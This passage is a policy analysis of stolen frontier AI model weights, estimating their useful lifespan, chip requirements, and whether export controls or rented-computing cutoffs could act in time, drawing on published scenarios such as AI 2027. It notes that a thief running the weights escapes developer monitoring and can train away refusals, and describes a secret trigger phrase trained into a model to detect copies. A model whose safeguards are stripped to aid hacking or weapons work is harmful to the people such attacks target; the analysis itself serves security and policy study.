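Banerjee argues that the weights of a released model are worth little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. A country such as Russia could not make money by stealing the weights and selling access to the model, because it lacks the chips and scale to match OpenAI's prices. Selling the weights to another government might bring in $100 million or more, but the buyer's model would also soon lose its lead.

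Cheaper models may end the commercial value of stolen weights even before a rival catches up. In AISI's July tests, attacking one network cost about $85 at list prices with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison is rough because list prices include a profit margin that a thief would not pay, and V4 Pro got less far into the network. Still, a thief with few chips might prefer a slightly weaker model that costs much less to run.

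A thief may also be able to rent a released model under a false name, so the main extra benefit of having the weights is freedom from the developer's control. Nevo points out that whoever runs the model independently avoids the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. These advantages matter a great deal for hacking or weapons research but little for ordinary business use.

Nevo disagrees that newer models soon make a theft unimportant. Even in a competition between states, Nevo says, stealing a model might give an attacker "years of advantage" over where they would otherwise have been. That is hard to reconcile with the measured gaps, the longest of which was 14 months. Nevo's examples were GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which came out when Chinese models were further behind. An attacker with no AI industry might need years to build such a model, but today it can download one that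 trails the best by about half a year.

An advantage of several years is more plausible if the stolen model speeds up AI research. Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. If a thief could use that model for nine months, the thief would complete research that would otherwise take 45 months, a gain of three years.

Banerjee thinks this could let a country that is behind leapfrog the leader, but in the example the thief does not get ahead. The victim has the same model, started using it earlier and probably has more chips for experiments. Avoiding a further three-year lag would be a huge benefit to the thief, but to overtake the victim it would also have to use the model better. The thief would gain less if it had too few chips to try out the model's ideas.

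Nevo says that for dangerous misuse, it doesn't matter that the company has an even more capable model a few months later. A stolen model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its successor comes out. This is clearly right about the company's newer models, but less clear about other models the thief could use. Once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability, the thief no longer needs the stolen one, so only the harm the thief can do before then is attributable to the theft.

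Even a few months can be enough for serious harm, particularly in hacking. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone can exploit them. If a closed model's weights are stolen, defenders lose that preparation time against the thief. Defenders can use preparation time to repair software, but there may be no comparable repair for a biological weapon.

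### What the thief keeps afterwards

Some benefits of a theft last longer than the model's lead. A hacker who uses a stolen model to enter a network can stay there after the model is out of date. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and is attributed by investigators to a group sponsored by Russian intelligence. The attackers planted backdoors in 18,000 organisations and chose more than 200 of them for further intrusion. By one estimate, they had undetected access for about 14 months. A team that gained such access in its first month with a stolen model could still have it well after Chinese models had caught up.

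A stolen model can also help the thief improve its own next models, most directly by producing training data. According to DSHR (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. A thief with the weights gets more from each answer, because a new model can learn from the probability the stolen model calculated for every possible next word, instead of only from the word it chose.

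The thief can also continue training the stolen model. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. K3 was far behind the leading American models on hacking tests in July, and K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges after its release in October. The tests differ, but the results suggest that a few months of further training can improve an existing model a lot. A thief with skilled engineers could do the same with stolen weights and keep them competitive for longer than the formula implies.

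Banerjee expects thieves to learn little about the developer's methods from the weights, unless the company trained the model on internal documents, which the thief could then ask the model about. A reader of the post doubted that even this would work, since current models do not seem to know all the methods used to train them. The thief is more likely to benefit from the model's help with programming and experiments. The Decoder notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers say their models already speed up their research.

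How long a theft would improve the thief's later models depends on what causes the capability gap. If China trails mainly because it has fewer chips and learns new methods later, those disadvantages would remain after a theft, and the gap would gradually reopen. The fairly steady gap of recent years suggests this, since Chinese developers have stayed several months behind despite having plenty of answers from American models to learn from. A single theft would then probably give them a head start of a year or two at most, unless the stolen model greatly sped up their research. But training on those answers, known as distillation, may have kept the gap from widening. If American companies block it, Chinese developers could fall further behind, and the weights of a leading model would stay useful for longer.

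## Which restrictions could act while a stolen model still matters

Running one copy of a stolen model requires only a few dozen chips, so chip controls can affect only uses that need a large share of the country's chips. The controls also have to take effect quickly, because weights copied on a model's release day would probably stay useful for four to eight months.

### How many chips each use takes

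American developers do not publish the sizes of their best models, so a large model of known size has to stand in for them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it by far the largest open-weight model when it came out in July 2026, according to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A thief can compress each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, often with little loss of quality. The weights then need

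2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per H100 = 17.5 chips

So the thief needs at least 18 H100s for the weights alone. Three ordinary eight-chip servers would provide 24, which leaves about 520 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The H20 has more memory than the H100, so 15 H20s can hold a model as large as K3. At 24 chips per copy, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought could hold 62,500 copies of a model that size. scaling01 mentions a rumour that Anthropic's Mythos has 10 trillion weights, which would need at least 63 H100s.

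The number of chips a thief needs depends mostly on how much text the model has to produce. Models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. The table uses two assumed speeds. An H100 produces 300 tokens a second in total across all its users, which is a cautious guess for a model this large, and an AI agent produces 50 tokens a second while it works.

| Use of the stolen model | H100-class chips needed | Share of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million |
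|---|---|---|
| Ten hacking teams with a copy each | 240 | 0.01% |
| A chat service for 100 million people, at 10,000 tokens each a day | 39,000 on average, perhaps 116,000 at busy times | 1% to 4% |
| Training a successor with 100 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 | 100,000 in one place for four months | 4% |
| 250,000 research agents and their experiments | 215,000 | 8% |
| Agents for 100 million workers, all busy at once | 17 million | 600% |

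The figure for research agents uses a ratio from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In mid-2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its best model and 25 percent for experiments, so the experiments take about four times as many chips as the agents.

These estimates are rough, but even if every chip did only a third as much work, the first four uses together would take less than half of the stock ChinaTalk counted. Only running agents across a whole economy needs more chips than China has.

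Training is harder than its 4 percent share suggests because it needs fast chips in one place. Much of China's stock consists of H20s, Huawei chips, and smuggled chips that are probably scattered among many buyers, so losing the rented chips abroad would hurt training more than their share of the total suggests.

Research differs from the other uses because the thief's speed matters relative to the victim's. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's compute by August 2027, and all of China has 10 percent. China could run as many research agents as OpenBrain with 12 percent of its compute. Matching OpenBrain's experiments would take another 50 percent of China's compute, and OpenBrain would still have more left for training than China. A compute shortage would therefore slow a thief's research mainly by limiting the experiments the agents could run.

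### From the theft to a new rule

A government can respond to a theft only after someone notices it. In *AI 2027*, software that monitors network traffic detects the theft the same morning. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expects the US government to find out within a month. Real intrusions can go unnoticed for much longer. The SolarWinds attackers went undetected for about 14 months.

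The government then has to establish who stole the model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret trigger phrase into its model. If someone later offered a suspiciously similar model to the public, the developer could enter the phrase and see whether the model reacted. This check would work against a thief who served millions of users, but a hacking team could keep its copy private. Hacking is therefore among the hardest uses to prove, and it also needs the fewest chips.

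Even a government that knows who is responsible may hesitate to act. The closest real example is the recent dispute over distillation. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies for distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024 (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). That was almost two years after the distillation began, although American developers had made accusations earlier.

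Washington was also slow to impose penalties. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government still had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

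The theft of a leading model's weights would probably get a faster response than distillation. Breaking into a company's servers is plainly a crime, whereas distillation takes place through many small requests and may not be illegal. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that nobody is certain which American laws prohibit distillation.

The timeline below assumes one month for detection, one for attribution and two for writing a rule. Two months is a short time to write a rule by past standards, since the memory rule came five months after the first reports of it. A government with a draft ready could move faster. BIS's rule on rented computing took effect four days after its announcement, though existing providers got 90 days to comply.

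| Event | Months after the theft |
|---|---|
| The thief has the model running | 1 |
| The US government learns of the theft | 1 |
| It names the thief | 2 |
| New restrictions take legal effect | 4 |
| Data centres abroad stop renting to Chinese companies | 4 to 7 |
| Weights stolen on release day lose their advantage | 4 to 8 |
| Weights stolen three months before release lose their advantage | 7 to 11 |
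| A total ban on new chips leaves China a quarter short of its expected compute | 10 to 16 |
| A memory restriction starts to reduce chip production | 16 to 23 |
| The first chips go missing because of a ban on chipmaking tools | 21 to 33 |

The range for a total chip ban uses the growth in compute that IFP expects. The early end assumes operators install chips as soon as they arrive, and the late end assumes they have a six-month backlog. The memory range assumes a stockpile as large as the one Chinese firms built before the last memory rule.

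In practice, a ban on finished chips would be much weaker than a total ban, because the United States cannot stop Chinese companies from making their own. IFP expects China to add 4.2 million H100e by the end of 2027, of which 1.8 million would be rented. If Chinese factories make 1 million of the rest, imports and smuggling supply the remaining 1.4 million, about a third of the total. By the shortfall formula, a ban that stopped all imports and smuggling would take two and a half years to leave China a quarter short.

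Cutting off rented computing is the only restriction that could take effect while weights stolen on release day are still useful, and only if the theft is detected quickly. The next table shows how many months of use the thief would have left after losing access to the rented chips. The figures still include three months between detection and the new rule.

| When the victim's government learns of the theft | What operators do | If the weights last 4 months | If they last 8 months | If they last 12 months |
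|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same day | Stop at once | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| The same day | Stop after 90 days | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| After 1 month | Stop at once | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| After 1 month | Stop after 90 days | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| After 6 months | Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After 6 months | Stop after 90 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stolen weights could stay useful for 12 months, because Chinese developers may need longer to match today's leading American model than the usual measures of the gap suggest. The analyst scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on one such measure. But scaling01 also extended the trends of two Chinese developers and estimated that China would match Mythos Preview almost nine months after its April announcement, with a range of about six and a half to twelve and a half months.

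That forecast was probably too long for hacking, where Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up within about six months, but it could still be right for other skills.

The 90-day notice period is the easiest of these delays for a government to change. If a government learns of a theft after a month and the stolen weights stay useful for eight months, giving operators no notice would make the cutoff affect the thief for three months longer. It would also punish data-centre companies that had nothing to do with the theft, and some might refuse to comply.

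### Matching restrictions to uses

In the table below, a restriction is in time if it leaves China with at least 25% less compute than expected while the use still depends on the stolen model. "Never" means the use needs so few chips that a 25% shortfall would not stop it.

| Use | Rented computing | Finished chips | Memory | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hacking operations | Never | Never | Never | Never |
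| A chat service for 100 million people | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Agents for a large workforce | In time if the weights last about 8 months | Late | Late | Late |
| Research agents and their experiments | In time if the weights last about 8 months | Late | Late | Late |
| Training a successor | In time | In time only if the ban stops nearly all new chips | Late | Late |

New export controls are more likely to act in time if the thief uses the stolen model to help train its own models, because that benefit lasts longer. The stolen model could give the thief's models a head start of a year or two, and a chip shortage in the second year would still reduce what the thief could do with that head start.

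The results for rented computing depend on China still renting a lot when the theft happens and on nearly all operators complying. If the November rule leads operators to drop most of their Chinese customers by February 2027, Washington would no longer have its fastest restriction available to respond to a theft later that year.

None of the restrictions in the table could prevent hacking, the use of a stolen model that should worry the victim most in the first months. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* expects hacking to be among the first AI skills to matter in geopolitics. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says that a government with a newly capable model could put it to use in the field in "weeks, not years." On the timeline above, a hacking team would have the model for three months before any new chip rule existed.

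A chip restriction that comes too late for one stolen model might still affect the next. Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise a leading developer's security from a level that stops criminal groups to one that stops the most capable states. The thief might steal a newer model during that year. A control that took effect in month 16, too late for the first model, would then limit what the thief could do with the newer one.

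### What published scenarios do about a theft

In *AI 2027*, China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027, and chip controls play almost no part in the immediate response. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company that receives the model, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The cyberattacks do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

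Washington tightens chip export controls only in August, six months after the theft, in response to the speed of AI research rather than the theft itself. By then DeepCent has tested Agent-2, put it to work and trained it further. DeepCent's research is half as fast as OpenBrain's, "mainly due to the compute deficit." The August controls have had no time to work, so that deficit comes from earlier controls and China's weak chip industry.

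The theft still helps DeepCent a great deal. DeepCent was about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft and is two months behind in August. OpenBrain has a better model within a month of the theft, but Agent-2 remains valuable to DeepCent because DeepCent has nothing as good. This fits the idea that how long a stolen model stays useful for research depends more on the thief's alternatives than on the victim's next release.

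In the scenario, the White House also has a contingency plan to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would widen its lead over DeepCent faster than any export control. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute would rise from 20 to 50 percent, and its advantage over DeepCent would grow from 2:1 to 5:1. Leaving China with a quarter less compute would raise that advantage only to 2.7:1. Moving existing chips avoids nearly all the delays of restricting new ones, but taking over data centres would be an extreme step, and most of the chips would come from companies that also do useful research.

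In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another AI Futures Project story, DeepCent again steals Agent-2 while more than six months behind. It fine-tunes the model to release under its own name. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to American companies' security teams. Releasing the model would make the theft fairly easy to prove, and serving it widely would take more chips than a hacking team would need.

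Under a proposed strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, each superpower would deter the other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. States would track high-end chips and fight smuggling mainly to keep powerful AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, rather than to slow a rival, much as they now guard the materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Sabotage can take effect within hours, so it avoids the delay of export controls, but it could also start a war.

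These are all stories or proposals, so they are not evidence of how long a real response would take. But they show that people who have thought about weight theft expect governments to respond first with better security and cyberattacks.

### Whether a late penalty can deter theft

A chip restriction could be useful even if it came too late to affect the stolen model, because the threat of it might prevent the theft. Leaders who weigh costs and benefits would hold back if

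chance of punishment × cost of the penalty > benefit of the theft

Suppose Beijing thought there was an 80 percent chance that Washington would detect the theft, an 80 percent chance that it would then identify the thief, and a 50 percent chance that it would then carry out its threat. The chance of punishment would be 32 percent, so to deter the theft, the penalty would have to hurt China more than three times as much as the theft helped it. These probabilities are made up, but they show why the threat has to be large and believable.

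Delay alone does not weaken the threat of new controls much, because China's government plans its chip industry over many years and would care about losing compute in 2029. It would care much less if it expected the contest over AI to be decided before then, and in that case it would also value the stolen model more.

Washington's record makes the threat less credible. It held back listings its own panel had approved and reversed its restrictions on the H20. Lohn recalls the hope after Presidents Obama and Xi met in 2015, when China seemed ready to give up cyber-espionage for commercial gain. He now hears less optimism about such restraint. Washington might have restored some credibility with the rule on rented computing, because it showed it would still impose a costly restriction.

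The threat also has to cover something Beijing wants to keep. Lohn suggests that Beijing may fear relying on foreign technology that could be cut off in a crisis. A government that turns away H200s is unlikely to forgo a valuable theft just to keep access to them.

Chinese companies want to keep their rented chips, and Chinese fabs want to keep ASML's maintenance. But the United States can threaten to take these away only if it has not already done so. After February 2027, China may have few rented chips left. The most serious remaining threat would then be to end maintenance, which even by the most drastic estimate would reduce China's compute by less than 2 percent in the first year. The United States would also need the Netherlands and Japan to agree, or would have to act against their wishes.

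Letting China depend on American technology and threatening to withdraw it would be the better way to deter theft, but restricting the technology from the start would do more to slow a thief. The evidence favours restricting it from the start, because the threat may never work and Washington would have to keep supplying the technology to maintain it. To be able to threaten to cut off a million rented H100e, for example, Washington would have to let Chinese laboratories train on them every day until the theft.

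### How a thief could prepare

A government that plans a theft knows its date before anyone else and can buy chips in advance. Beijing could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, or allow Chinese companies to import all the H200s the United States permits them to buy, about a million. At the growth rate IFP expects, a million extra H200s would offset about four months of a total ban. The shortfall would then reach a quarter 14 to 20 months after the theft instead of 10 to 16.

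Buying finished chips in advance costs little, but stockpiling spare parts and memory ties up money until a restriction comes. Preparing to lose rented computing would mean moving the work to China beforehand, which requires chips that are scarce there.

A sudden wave of chip imports might be a sign to Washington that something was about to happen, but a weak one, because Chinese companies also rush to buy whenever they expect tighter rules. So far Beijing has instead kept foreign chips out. This may be a slower way to prepare for a cutoff, since a country that relies on its own chips would be less affected by one, although it has less compute today.

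The thief can also prepare by choosing when to steal. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders believe they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will improve its security after a theft. They must choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that they might not be able to reach. If they also expected a chip cutoff in response, they would have a reason to wait until new data centres were running. The threat of a cutoff might therefore delay a theft even if it did not prevent one, which would give the victim more time to improve its security.

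### Controls imposed before the theft

If a restriction is already working when the weights are stolen, there is no further wait for it to take effect. Assuming the growth that IFP expects, a total ban on new chips that began four months after the theft would leave China 17 percent short of its expected compute eight months after the theft. A ban that began a year before the theft would leave it 61 percent short by then. Real bans are weaker, but starting early would still help.

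Anthropic similarly argues that if the United States and its allies stopped smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation now, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China's best models. Models that American companies released in 2028 would then have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from such controls, and its estimate is a judgement without a published calculation. The lead would also be far longer than the gap found in most recent measurements.

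Successful controls would make theft more attractive. With a capability gap of 18 months, weights stolen on release day would stay useful for 17 months instead of three to seven. Lohn observes that withholding a model creates a similar motive, because China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it can do. Strict controls therefore make it more important to protect the weights. Lohn recommends that Congress demand proof of good security from AI developers before giving them public support such as energy, water or looser regulation.

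A longer gap would also give controls imposed after a theft more time to work. With an 18-month gap, a near-total ban on new chips could leave China 25% short of compute before the stolen model lost its value. A thief that had been under controls for years would also have fewer chips to run the model on. For uses that need a lot of compute, these two effects probably outweigh the stronger motive to steal. They do not outweigh it for hacking, because a few dozen chips would be enough at any point.

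### If AI matches top researchers in 2027

How much any of this matters depends partly on when AI can do AI research by itself. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their threshold is an AI system that a company would choose, working without humans, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

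Their main evidence is the research organisation METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Most of the trends they extended point to a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. They also warn that if a company builds such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

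If they are right, new restrictions on chipmaking tools would take effect only after the event. A tool ban imposed in December 2026 would first reduce chip output between May 2028 and May 2029. A cutoff of rented computing could take effect by February 2027, and a total ban on new chips could leave China a quarter short of computing power by mid-2027. Older controls would also matter, because the memory rule of December 2024 may finally reduce Huawei's output in 2027 and SMIC still has no EUV machines.

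Faster research also makes each month of delay in a restriction matter more. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month by June 2027. Wafers would still take about five months to become finished chips, and in that time OpenBrain would make as much algorithmic progress as it would ordinarily make in five years.

Defenders of tool controls answer that compute will still matter in the 2030s. The chip policy researcher who estimated that such controls would affect AI models around 2030 also argued that China is unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035. With ten times as much compute, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents even if the two countries' models were equally good. After a successful theft, both countries would have the same model but not the same number of chips.

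People disagree about whether export controls would help if transformative AI arrives soon. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, controls could give the United States an advantage if it arrives within two or three years. If it takes a decade or more, China might become self-sufficient in chips first, and the controls would have sped up its independence while costing American companies sales. But the critic of chip policy discussed earlier argued that new policies would come too late if timelines are short.

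Considering each restriction separately resolves much of this disagreement. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, limits on rented computing and finished chips could matter, but new limits on chipmaking tools could not. If it arrives in the early 2030s, tool controls would have had time to hold back Chinese chip production. If it takes until the late 2030s, the case for tool controls depends on whether China has built its own EUV machines by then. UBS analysts do not expect China to do so for a decade.

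Washington cannot safely pick one of these dates, because a single revision has moved the forecasts by about as long as a ban on chipmaking tools takes to affect chip supply. *AI 2027* pushed back its median forecast for superhuman AI coders by a year and a half in July 2025. In August 2026, its most bullish forecaster gave only even odds that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029. By November, all of its forecasters thought this was likely to happen in 2027.
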